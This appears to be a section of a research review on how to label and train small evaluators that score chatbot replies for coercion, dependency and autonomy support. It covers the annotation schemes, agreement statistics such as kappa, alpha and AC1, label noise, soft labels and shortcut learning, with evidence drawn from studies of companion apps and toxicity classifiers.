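Nguyen and colleagues built a coding scheme of 14 behaviors and 35 harms from 44 papers on reliance and 69 on harm. They applied it to conversations that adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika had donated for an earlier study. After removing transcripts that were only role-play, they had 114 from 110 people. Three to five coders read each transcript, marked every user message for each code, and kept the codes that a majority supported.

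They found at least one of the 14 behaviors in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2 per cent) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5 per cent). The first figure is a weaker measure of dependency than it seems. Of the 1,711 instances of the behaviors, 62 per cent were either disclosures about the user's private life (608) or cases of treating the AI as a genuine companion (457), and Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is inherently harmful. The code closest to the everyday sense of dependency, relying on the AI for comfort, relief or closeness, appears in 16 transcripts (14 per cent).

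The scheme also doesn't fully separate behavior from harm, because it lists "dependency" among the harms as well. The definition covers relying on the AI for support, care or guidance, which becomes a potential problem when it is excessive or reduces autonomy. Dependency was the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence on the AI. Some of that association exists because the two categories describe nearly the same thing, so it can't show that dependence leads to harm.

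Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the team used prompted language models to read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measure the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four measure conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, reliance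 and dependency, and vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues refer to "potential" disempowerment because a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values. They draw an analogy to a doctor, whose control over a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about the illness creates a potential for disempowerment whether or not the doctor abuses it. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as regret over sending a message that the AI had drafted. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 of the 1.5 million) and of actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270), but found no actual distortion of value judgments. They treat these rates as likely lower bounds, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to return and tell it.

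| | Nguyen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the labels | Human coders | Prompted language models |
| What gets a label | One user message, read in context | One whole conversation |
| Scale | Present or absent | None, mild, moderate or severe |
| Main sign of dependency | Turning to the AI for comfort, relief or closeness | Distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable |
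| Telling the AI about private troubles | An overreliance-related behavior | Not evidence of dependency |
| Sign of actual harm | A bad outcome linked to the AI | Regret, or acting on a false belief |

The list of exclusions is perhaps the most useful part of Sharma and colleagues' scheme. Long conversations, frequent sessions, gratitude and affection for the AI do not count as dependency, and affection has its own scale. The rater has to ask, "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the user can function normally without it, the rating should be "none", however heavy the use.

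The two schemes therefore classify some ordinary messages differently. Nguyen and colleagues give "My parents have been fighting, and it's been really hard on me" as an example of private disclosure, one of their 14 behaviors. Under the other scheme, this message is not evidence of dependency. That scheme also classifies requests for reassurance as delegated judgments and actions rather than dependency, unless the user also struggles without the AI. Manir and Oates's benchmark, by contrast, has a category called reassurance dependence.

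Labelers can still disagree when the rules are explicit. One of Sharma and colleagues' examples of moderate dependency is a person with chronic anxiety who has used the AI three or four times a week for six months. This person also sees a therapist, and texts a partner or does breathing exercises when the AI is unavailable. These alternatives are harder and slower, but they work. A labeler could therefore defend a rating of "none" or "mild" under the rule about functioning normally. A small evaluator trained on such labels would learn whichever reading the labelers preferred.

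Neither scheme has a scale for coercion, and many of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues contain little pressure from the AI. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and the chatbot supplied them. A coercion evaluator could correctly give each reply a low score even though the user was no longer speaking to their partner in their own words.

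### Reply, message, conversation or person

The same codes can make a problem look common or rare, depending on whether one counts transcripts or messages. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, overreliance-related behaviors occur in 63.2 per cent of transcripts but only 9.8 per cent of user messages. Five transcripts contain 61 per cent of the messages with such a code, so an average over messages mostly describes a few people.

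Psychologists who observe behavior have coded it in units of different lengths. In *Teacher-Student Interactions of Autistic Adolescents* (2025), coders labeled a teacher's individual utterances as supporting autonomy, thwarting it or neither. The physical education study used five-minute intervals, and *Balancing boundaries* used a whole task that parent and child did together. The questionnaires cover a much longer period, since a student who rates "I feel understood by my instructor" is summing up a course.

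What a rating means also depends on whose words the rater marks. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) studied 38 students who used an AI wellbeing coach for a week, and found "autonomy" in 10.5 per cent of the students' messages. They coded only what the students wrote, so "autonomy" meant that a student expressed a choice, preference or limit. When the coach asked whether there was anything else to discuss, one student answered, "Not really, I'm already feeling tired." The student was asserting autonomy, but the reply doesn't show that the coach supported it, and a pushy coach might get more such messages than a considerate one.

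A small evaluator given only a single reply can rate controlling language reasonably well, because orders, reasons and options are all in the text, although it will miss what the user asked for. It cannot rate dependency, which is a fact about the user. A reply can at most invite dependency, as "message me as soon as you wake up" does, and the user may ignore the invitation. A developer could accurately label this score "dependency-inviting language".

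Scoring whole conversations helps, but it can miss patterns that develop across several of them. Another of Sharma and colleagues' examples of moderate dependency involves 15 to 20 conversations over three months, yet their classifier reads one conversation at a time, so it can detect such a history only if the user mentions it. Nguyen and colleagues found only one case of compulsive return, meaning that a person keeps coming back despite trying to stop. That may reflect the data more than the users, because among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, which is hardly long enough for a failed attempt to stop. Nguyen and colleagues suggest measuring compulsive use and the displacement of human relationships through usage records over time and users' own reports.

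### Whether a neutral definition is possible

"Coercive" and "dependent" are criticisms as well as descriptions. Choosing a moralized baseline for coercion requires deciding what a chatbot owes its users, and defining excessive reliance requires a view on how people should live. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their labels can contain assumptions about how people ought to seek support, and they worry most about users with few other sources of it. A critic could conclude that a coercion score measures only its developer's moral views.

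The critic is right that the definitions are not neutral, but scores based on them can still be valid. In official unemployment figures, whether to count a student who wants part-time work as unemployed is partly a policy judgment, but once statisticians have made it, a survey can count such students well or badly. Similarly, once a rubric classes orders without a choice as coercive, a rater can be wrong about whether a reply contains one. This is consistent with Wertheimer's view that the right baseline depends on the question. A regulator looking for threats and a coach worried about nagging can both have valid scores, as long as neither uses the other's.

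Developers can also check how much the disagreement matters in a given case by scoring the same replies under two defensible definitions. If chatbot A scores as less coercive than chatbot B under both, the comparison doesn't depend on which of the two they choose. If the order reverses, they have to say which definition the published ranking uses and why.

Sharma and colleagues try to avoid imposing a standard by judging each conversation against the user's own values. This is attractive but not quite neutral, since it assumes that people do better when they live by their own values. Those values are also mostly missing from the transcript, so raters often can't apply the standard without asking the user, which is why the study had to measure disempowerment potential. Users' approval is no substitute, since users gave conversations with more disempowerment potential higher ratings than average.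 Raters could instead use a standard they can see in the text, but it would always be open to dispute.

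## How much annotators disagree and what their disagreement limits

Even when a rubric defines "coercion", two people who apply it to the same reply will sometimes give different ratings. Developers train a classifier on some of these ratings and test it against others, so the disagreement affects both steps and limits how accurate the classifier can appear, however good it is.

### Measures of agreement

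Suppose that two raters, A and B, read 100 replies and mark each one as coercive or not.

| | B: coercive | B: not coercive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coercive | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| A: not coercive | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They give the same label to 80 replies, so their percentage agreement is 80 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read a word. If A handed out "coercive" at random to 45 per cent of the replies and B to 35 per cent, both would say "coercive" for about 15.75 per cent (.45 × .35) and "not coercive" for about 35.75 per cent (.55 × .65), which makes 51.5 per cent in all. Cohen's kappa asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

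κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Basic kappa handles only two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, even when some raters skipped some items. Alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can also decide how much each mismatch counts, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 1 against a 2. For the table above, alpha is also about 0.59.

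The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical ratings, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between replies. If differences between replies contribute a variance of 0.6 and differences between raters scoring the same reply contribute 0.4, the intraclass correlation is 0.6. One version counts it as disagreement when a rater is always a point harsher than the others, and another ignores it. Constant harshness matters for some uses of a score but not others, so a published figure means little unless readers know which version it is.

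Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the categories. In the table, π is 0.40, so chance agreement is 0.48, and AC1 is 0.62. AC1 is close to kappa here because the two labels are fairly balanced.

### When one label dominates

Coercive replies are probably rare in the output of a decent chatbot, and when a label is rare, measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of statistic. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined what supporters do in emotional-support conversations. Two authors classified supporters' messages as nurturant (comfort and reassurance) or action-facilitating (advice and information). After practicing on about 550 excerpts and revising their codebook along the way, they agreed 81.2 per cent of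 the time in a final test on 96 new excerpts. The same ratings gave a kappa of 0.333 and an AC1 of 0.740.

Only one set of counts fits all these figures. The coders agreed on "nurturant" 71 times and on "action-facilitating" 7 times, and disagreed on the other 18 excerpts, 13 in one direction and 5 in the other. Chance agreement is 72 per cent under kappa's formula, because two people who both say "nurturant" most of the time will often agree by chance. Under AC1's formula it is 28 per cent.

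Ting and colleagues report AC1 in their main text because high base rates deflate kappa. But high base rates can also inflate AC1. Two raters who each independently marked a random 5 per cent of replies as coercive, without reading any of them, would be expected to get an AC1 of about 0.90.

| Raters | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, above | 80% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 75% |
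| Ting and colleagues' coders | 81% | 0.33 | 0.74 | 44% |
| Two raters guessing at random | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 5% |

The last column shows how often, when one rater uses the rarer label, the other does too. The guessers have the highest AC1 in the table, but they almost never give the rarer label to the same reply. A coercion evaluator is meant to find rare cases, so the last column is probably the most useful one for its developer, but few papers report it. In *AROMA*, when one coder labeled a message action-facilitating, the other agreed less than half the time.

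Ting and colleagues then used a prompted model to label all their conversations. Their headline accuracy figures come only from excerpts on which both coders agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. For a second label, the kind of move the supporter makes (such as asking or advising), the model matched the coders in 81 per cent of the 79 excerpts they agreed on. Over all 100 excerpts, it matched one coder in 77 per cent and the other in 69 per cent. By subtraction, on the 21 disputed excerpts it gave the first coder's label 13 times, the second coder's 5 times and a different one 3 times. That imbalance could be due to chance. But any system that outputs a single label has to favor one side in a dispute, and testing it only on undisputed excerpts can't show which side it favors.

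### Agreement on signs of overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues could estimate Krippendorff's alpha for 36 of the 49 behaviors and harms that their coders looked for in companion-app transcripts. The other 13 were all harms that the coders never confirmed in any transcript. The median alpha was 0.76, which is good for such intimate and ambiguous material. Alpha was 0.79 for emotional dependence on the AI. The lowest was 0.53, for compulsive return, but that estimate could easily be far off because the coders confirmed only one instance.

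Nguyen and colleagues also report percentage agreement, which is harder to interpret than alpha. For compulsive return it is 56.2 per cent. If pairs of coders had agreed on only that share of yes-or-no decisions, alpha could not have exceeded about 0.12. The coders must also have agreed that the behavior was absent from nearly all of the 12,726 user messages. The percentages therefore seem to cover only some of the messages, perhaps those that at least one coder had marked, and should not be read as agreement over the whole collection.

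All these figures describe the coders' independent work. Before the majority vote, the coders reviewed one another's labels and accepted or disputed them. The final labels are probably better than any one coder's, because a second look catches slips, but their reliability is unknown. Recalculating alpha after the review wouldn't measure it, because people who have seen each other's answers tend to converge. To measure it, a second team would have to code the same transcripts and reach its own consensus.

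Majority voting also strengthens whatever most raters already tend to do. If raters work independently and each notices an open threat 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three will catch 90 per cent of threats. But if each notices a mild appeal to guilt only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three will catch 35 per cent of them and a majority of five 32 per cent. An evaluator trained on those labels would learn to treat mild appeals to guilt as usually acceptable, and adding raters would reinforce that tendency.

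### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Unreliable labels lower the correlation between an evaluator's scores and the labels by an amount that a short derivation gives exactly. Write the evaluator's score as X = T + e, where T is the consistent part and e is random error, and the label as Y = U + f in the same way. The reliability of the score, r_X, is the share of its variance that comes from T, and r_Y is the corresponding share for the label. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y. They do increase the variance of both, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together. So:

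observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_X × r_Y)

Suppose an evaluator's scores would correlate .80 with the coercion ratings if neither contained random error. If the evaluator has a reliability of .9 and the labels come from single raters with a reliability of .5, the developer will observe a correlation of about .54. Even if the error-free correlation were perfect, the observed one would be only about .67, so a developer who expected something near 1 might discard a good evaluator.

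The right reliability for the evaluator, r_X, depends on whether the question is about one trained copy or the training method. A trained encoder gives the same text the same score every time, and users will get the quirks of whichever copy the developer deploys, so r_X is 1 for that copy. A study of how well the training method works in general should use the lower reliability found by comparing separately trained copies.

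Averaging several raters makes the labels more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters when one rater's reliability is *r*:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters averaged | Reliability if one rater has 0.4 | Highest observable correlation | Reliability if one rater has 0.6 | Highest observable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
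| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Much of the gain from adding raters comes from the second and third. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, when they simulated the choice between prompted judges, going from one human rating per item to three improved the choice more than anything else they varied. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or block an output differed from that of the whole population of raters on 30 per cent of items, so a flawless evaluator tested against those single ratings would have appeared wrong on those items.

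Researchers can also reverse the attenuation formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. In the example above, .54 divided by .67 recovers the true .80. This correction is useful but sensitive to errors in the reliability estimate. If the developer had underestimated the labels' reliability at .3, the corrected correlation would be slightly over 1, which is impossible. It seems safer to also publish the uncorrected correlation and the reliability estimate.

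### Bias that raters share

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but raters' errors often aren't. If raters all tend to see any imperative as coercive, this shared bias increases their agreement and so inflates every reliability statistic above.

If 40 per cent of the variance in one rater's scores came from coercion, 30 per cent from this shared reaction to imperatives and 30 per cent from noise, one rater's reliability would be .70. The average of five raters would have a reliability of .92, which most researchers would call excellent. An evaluator that measured coercion perfectly would correlate .73 with that average, while one that had learned the raters' own mixture of coercion and imperatives would correlate .96. With an unlimited number of raters, the correlations would be .76 and 1.00, so more ratings would only make the developer more confident in wrongly choosing the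 biased evaluator.

A low correlation can therefore result from unreliable labels, which agreement statistics help to detect. A very high correlation may mean only that the evaluator has the same bias as the raters. The ratings alone cannot rule this out, because the bias looks exactly like signal.

### Why raters disagree

Two raters might give a 2 and a 4 to the reply that told the student to close the laptop and go to bed, for at least four possible reasons.

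| Source | What might have happened | How to check | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One rater skimmed and missed an order | Ask the same rater again a week later | Averaging, or a second look |
| Vague instructions | The rubric mentions guilt but doesn't cover reminders of the user's own promise | Ask both raters to explain their scores | A clearer rubric |
| Missing context | One rater assumed that the student wanted a strict coach | Show both raters the student's preferences | More context for raters and evaluator |
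| Different values | One rater thinks a friend should be blunt about sleep, and the other thinks it is the student's business | See whether the gap survives the other three checks | A decision about whose judgment counts |

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) similarly separates disagreement that better design can resolve from disagreement that reflects who the annotators are. The two can look identical in the data. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that researchers often treat all disagreement as "human label variation", and that it is less clear how to diagnose its different parts from annotation records. A rater's consistency is a partial guide. A rater who always penalizes imperatives is consistent but may still disagree with everyone else.

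Asking annotators for their reasons gives better evidence of whether a disagreement reflects a mistake or a legitimate difference in reading. For VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label, giving 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label-explanation pair was valid. A label is probably a mistake if even the annotator who chose it no longer considers it valid, and probably a legitimate reading if annotators who chose differently accept it. Developers could do the same for a few hundred replies rated for coercion, though with four raters, each original label would need four more judgments.

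Some disagreement comes from the answer format. If a form allows only "coercive" or "not coercive", a rater who finds both reasonable has to pick one. Suppose 30 raters in 100 would accept only "coercive", 40 only "not coercive", and 30 either. If the raters who accept either all choose "not coercive", only 30 per cent of the ratings will be "coercive", although 60 per cent of the raters consider that label reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful as three without it.

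The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen with multiple-answer ratings. But this advantage depends on how many raters would accept more than one answer. The first version included a case study of toxic comments for which only forced choices existed, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many raters who had not picked "toxic" would also have accepted it. When they assumed 30 per cent, the judge chosen for its agreement with forced choices matched the raters' decision on 55 per cent of comments, compared with 84 per cent for the best judge. When they assumed 20 per cent, the judge chosen this way was the best of the five, at 68 per cent, while one chosen with a multiple-answer measure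 reached 52 per cent. A developer would have to collect some multiple-answer ratings to know which situation applies.

Ting and colleagues' coders saw the user's next message and could use it to resolve ambiguous cases. This makes sense for studying past conversations, but an evaluator trained on such labels and used to choose a reply would have to score each candidate before the user has answered.

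Choosing raters selectively can also reduce disagreement. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected judgments of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. In their first pilot, they recruited people by country of residence, and some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest. They then also required annotators to be nationals born in the country, which fitted their aim of recording how each dialect community judges sexism. Similarly dropping outliers from a coercion study would raise alpha, but it might also remove the people most sensitive to pressure.

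### Averaging, discussion and soft labels

Averaging ratings reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it discards the spread. A reply that five annotators all rate 3 has the same mean as one they rate 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, so an evaluator that outputs one number will learn the same target from both. The annotators agree that the first reply is mildly coercive, but some find the second harmless and others find it alarming.

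Discussion works better for disagreements caused by vague instructions than for those caused by different values. It shows which sentence in the rubric annotators read differently, but when their values differ, the result may depend on who argues more confidently. Keeping the ratings from before the discussion takes no extra work and lets others see what changed.

Soft labels preserve disagreement among raters by training the model to predict the proportion who gave each answer. If two of three raters call a comment sexist, the target for "sexist" is two-thirds. For a five-point coercion scale, the evaluator would need five outputs, one for each level, instead of a single number.

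The evidence for soft labels is encouraging but mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments that leave a premise unstated. With soft labels, the share of implicit cases detected rose from 60.8 to 70.6 per cent, but the training objective also changed, so the disagreement information may not explain the whole gain. Detecting implicit pressure is a similar problem, since raters disagree most about cases where the pressure is not stated outright. According to *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), recent studies of how sentences connect have consistently found that soft labels have an advantage over majority labels.

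Bazaid and Zubiaga trained small encoders on 6,731 comments, each labelled by three raters, using majority labels, soft labels or separate predictions for each rater. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the three methods. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions reliably identified which comments were contested.

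Part of that failure may come from having only three raters. If half the population would call a comment sexist, three randomly chosen people will still all agree a quarter of the time, so the data will show no disagreement on many contested comments. A developer who wants an evaluator to flag disputed replies probably needs more raters per reply, perhaps on a smaller set of replies.

### Predicting individual raters and groups

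Another approach is to predict each annotator's label and combine the predictions afterwards. The Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition, gave teams four datasets that kept every annotator's label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that the three best systems all took this approach, building the distribution of labels from their predictions for individual annotators. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* how they showed a large language model examples of each annotator's past labels. They also found it promising to train a small encoder, RoBERTa, directly on label distributions. The winning team found past ratings very helpful and demographic details almost no help, although another team did gain from using nationality and ethnicity.

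Systems that predict individual annotators' labels beat a simple baseline only modestly when many people did the rating. On irony, with 506 annotators, the winning system got 28.9 per cent of labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. On a six-point sarcasm scale, its average error was about 0.8 of a point, against 1.2 for the baseline. A small encoder did much better on two datasets in which the same four people had rated everything, cutting the error on one of them from 34.5 to 12.4 per cent. But the best systems on those datasets also took as input the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which won't exist for a reply that a chatbot has just produced. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, whereas a chatbot's new users will have no earlier ratings to learn from.

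*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings. Errors were larger for annotators who disagreed more with the others, and annotators who had supplied more ratings were not predicted significantly better. Predicting individuals therefore works worst for the people whom a majority vote overrules, though it may still serve them better than a vote that ignores them. Some of these annotators may have been careless, which would make them hard for any method to predict.

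Reporting each group's ratings separately is less ambitious and easier to check. If experienced coaches and people who have left controlling relationships rate the same replies differently for coercion, a developer can publish both averages. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree, which avoids assuming that age or gender explains the split. Jury learning predicts each annotator's answer and lets the developer choose whose predicted answers count.

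Results from small groups of annotators can be misleading. Bazaid and Zubiaga had three annotators for each dialect, two men and one woman, all aged between 20 and 31, and each group rated different comments. Any difference between the groups could come from the community, the comments or the individual annotators. They suggest collecting further ratings in which several communities rate the same comments. A comparison of coaches and former victims would also need both groups to rate the same material.

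### Whether to keep disagreement in the labels

The best reason to keep a record of raters' disagreement about coercion is that it can show how users will react. If a quarter of careful raters feel pushed by a reply, perhaps a quarter of users will too, and a majority label of "not coercive" hides them. A majority label also makes testing less fair, because it marks an evaluator wrong for agreeing with the minority of raters. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes disagreement deconvolution, a method that tries to separate a model's errors from disagreement among the human raters.

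One argument against building an evaluator to reproduce annotators' disagreement is that much of it is poor measurement. Raters get tired and rubrics leave gaps, so the evaluator would learn the resulting confusion. The developer also needs a rule for whether the chatbot sends a reply, and a distribution over five levels doesn't provide one. Some raters also don't apply the rubric's definition, and counting their answers as a perspective would blur that definition.

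Both arguments seem right about different sources of disagreement. A developer can first fix the rubric and supply missing context, using a pilot of perhaps 100 replies, and only then treat the remaining disagreement as information. Guerdan and colleagues found that rating errors had little effect on which judge ranked best, because the same faulty ratings affected every candidate, but a large effect on estimates of how common a problem was. A team that only wants to choose between two evaluators can probably average the ratings, but one that wants to publish how often its chatbot pressures people should also show the range across raters, which requires keeping the individual ratings.

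## What a small model learns from the labels

Training reduces the average gap between the model's scores and the ratings collected with the rubric, using anything in the text that helps. The model will therefore learn to respond partly to coercion and partly to wording that happened to go with coercion in the training replies.

### From text to score

Software called a tokenizer splits the opening of the reply to the student with exams, "Close the laptop, go to bed", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of about 50,000. The encoder looks up a vector for each token, adds a second vector that marks its position, and passes the results through several layers. DistilRoBERTa has six layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "close" comes to reflect a command about a laptop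 rather than the sense "nearby". Pooling then gives the single vector *h* for the whole text.

A regression head computes the score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* and compares it with the rating *y*. Over *N* replies, the loss is the average squared error:

L = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each training step changes every weight in the direction that lowers this loss. For the weight on the *j*th number in *h*, the change is

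Δwⱼ = −η × (2/N) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ) × hᵢⱼ

where η is a small step size. The weight rises if replies with a high *h*ⱼ currently score below their ratings, and falls if they score above them. The formula contains only scores, ratings and features of the text, so the rubric's definition can influence training only through the ratings. The same procedure also adjusts the encoder, which changes what *h* represents. A classification head has one output per level and a different loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct level), but its weights also move according to prediction error times feature.

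### Why shortcuts survive training

Suppose a developer has 1,000 replies, half labeled coercive (1) and half not (0), and that orders are common in the coercive half.

| | Contains an order | No order |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled coercive | 450 | 50 |
| Labeled not coercive | 100 | 400 |

A model that gives every reply 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A model that detects only orders can reduce its loss to 0.126 by giving 0.82 to replies that contain an order, since 450 of those 550 have the positive label, and 0.11 to the rest, since 50 of those 450 do. It classifies 85 per cent of the replies correctly and would do about as well on held-out replies from the same source. These results depend only on the counts, so they would be the same if the first column were headed "mentions exams".

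Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but lies outside the construct or covers only part of it. The shortcut leaves half of the loss, which comes from the 50 coercive replies without orders and the 100 harmless replies with them. A model can reduce that half only by learning something else. But if orders appeared in 495 of the coercive replies and 5 of the harmless ones, only ten replies would show the difference between giving orders and coercion, and a model could memorize them.

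Each of the three relational constructs has an obvious candidate for a shortcut.

| Score | Likely shortcut | Scored too high | Scored too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Imperative verbs | "Breathe. Sip some water." | "Most people who cared about their family would stay." |
| Dependency | Affectionate words | "Lovely news about your sister! Big hugs." | "Run every decision past me first." |
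| Autonomy support | "It's your choice" | "It's your choice, but only one option is sane." | "You could email your tutor or wait until Monday. Which suits you?" |

The classifier can also learn to use length as a shortcut for autonomy support, since replies that give reasons and options tend to be longer. It can use topic in the same way. If most of the dependency examples come from conversations about loneliness, it may give a high dependency score to anything said to a lonely user. If the raters hear another community's directness as pressure, the classifier can learn to treat that community's dialect as a sign of coercion.

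The most worrying errors in a coercion score involve guilt. A crude evaluator might start at 1.5, add 0.8 for each order and subtract 0.5 for a phrase that offers a choice. It would give 3.9 to the original reply to the student, which contains three orders, and the same score to "Breathe. Sip some water. Text your sister." But it would give 1.0, the lowest possible score, to this reply: "It's completely up to you, of course. I just remember how proud you were of that rule, and it would break my heart a little to see you let yourself down again." A rubric that counts guilt would put that reply at 3 or 4. An autonomy evaluator that relied on "up to you" would also give it a high score, so the two wrong scores would seem to support each other.

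### Identity terms and dialect in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers have a longer record of such failures, which Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (two of the three work for a company that builds safety systems). In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers can mistake words naming a group for signs of toxicity when those words appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive than other tweets. Annotators who were told the likely dialect of such a tweet were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was already in the labels. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

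Later tests with HateCheck, a set of short hateful and harmless statements, suggest how training data creates these errors. Four systems correctly classified only about 18 to 40 per cent of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but little friendly use of slurs. If so, a developer could reduce the "breathe" problem by adding harmless orders to the training set.

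The pattern has persisted. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that the widely used toxic-bert scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. Sabadin and colleagues tested a newer toxicity classifier, built on the encoder XLM-RoBERTa-large, on HateCheck statements. In English, it flagged 52 per cent of harmless statements that resemble hate and missed 42 per cent of hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults. Given one statement of each kind, it scored the hateful one higher 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Three language models built for safety screening did so 73, 84 and 87 per cent of the time. Greater size helped, as the larger two did better, but the best model still flagged 61 per cent of the harmless statements at its normal threshold.

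Evidence on models that score chatbot replies is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which are trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. When software translated the test material into African American Language, the models' accuracy fell by four points on average, and all 17 scored the translations lower than the originals. But raters had given the second stage of the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty may be for awkward text. On 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored the African American version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Developers need to measure dialect effects for each evaluator because the direction can vary.

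Even perfect use of the words in a message may not be enough to score relational constructs, which can also depend on who sent it and why. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old by an unknown adult or by an older sibling planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset that pairs identical messages in this way for grooming, coercion or scams.

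### Templates and model-written dialogues

Few developers can pay several people to rate each of thousands of replies. A cheaper method is to write templates for each category, as Manir and Oates did for their benchmark, and let software fill in the details. Each reply's category is then known in advance, but the template's wording may reveal it. If, for example, every "manipulative care" template contains "after all we've been through", a classifier can learn just that phrase. A random split will put the phrase in the test set too, so test accuracy will be misleadingly high.

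Such leaks have produced high scores elsewhere. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies was almost perfect at recognizing sensitive documents until the researchers removed leftover classification markings. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier that used six surface features told true answers from false ones in HaluEval, a test of hallucination, with an AUC of 0.973. (AUC is the chance that a random item of one kind scores above a random item of the other.) The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The same features were nearly useless on some other datasets, with an AUC of 0.509 on one, so careful construction can avoid the problem.

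Dialogues written by a language model have more varied wording, but they still reflect their source. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes simulated users built by training models on different collections of real conversations. A classifier trained only on the real conversations could identify which of two collections a simulated conversation was based on 59 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

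Model-written dialogues can still be good training material. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) found that they preserved the power imbalance between bullies and victims in real cyberbullying. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Effective Datasets for Emotion Recognition in Conversations?* (2025), emotion classifiers trained on generated dialogues outperformed their original versions on three existing benchmarks. Existing benchmarks are a good test because clues to the labels that leaked into the generated text would not help on text from elsewhere. It is unclear whether the result carries over to guilt or dependency, since speakers often name their emotions but rarely say that they are applying pressure.

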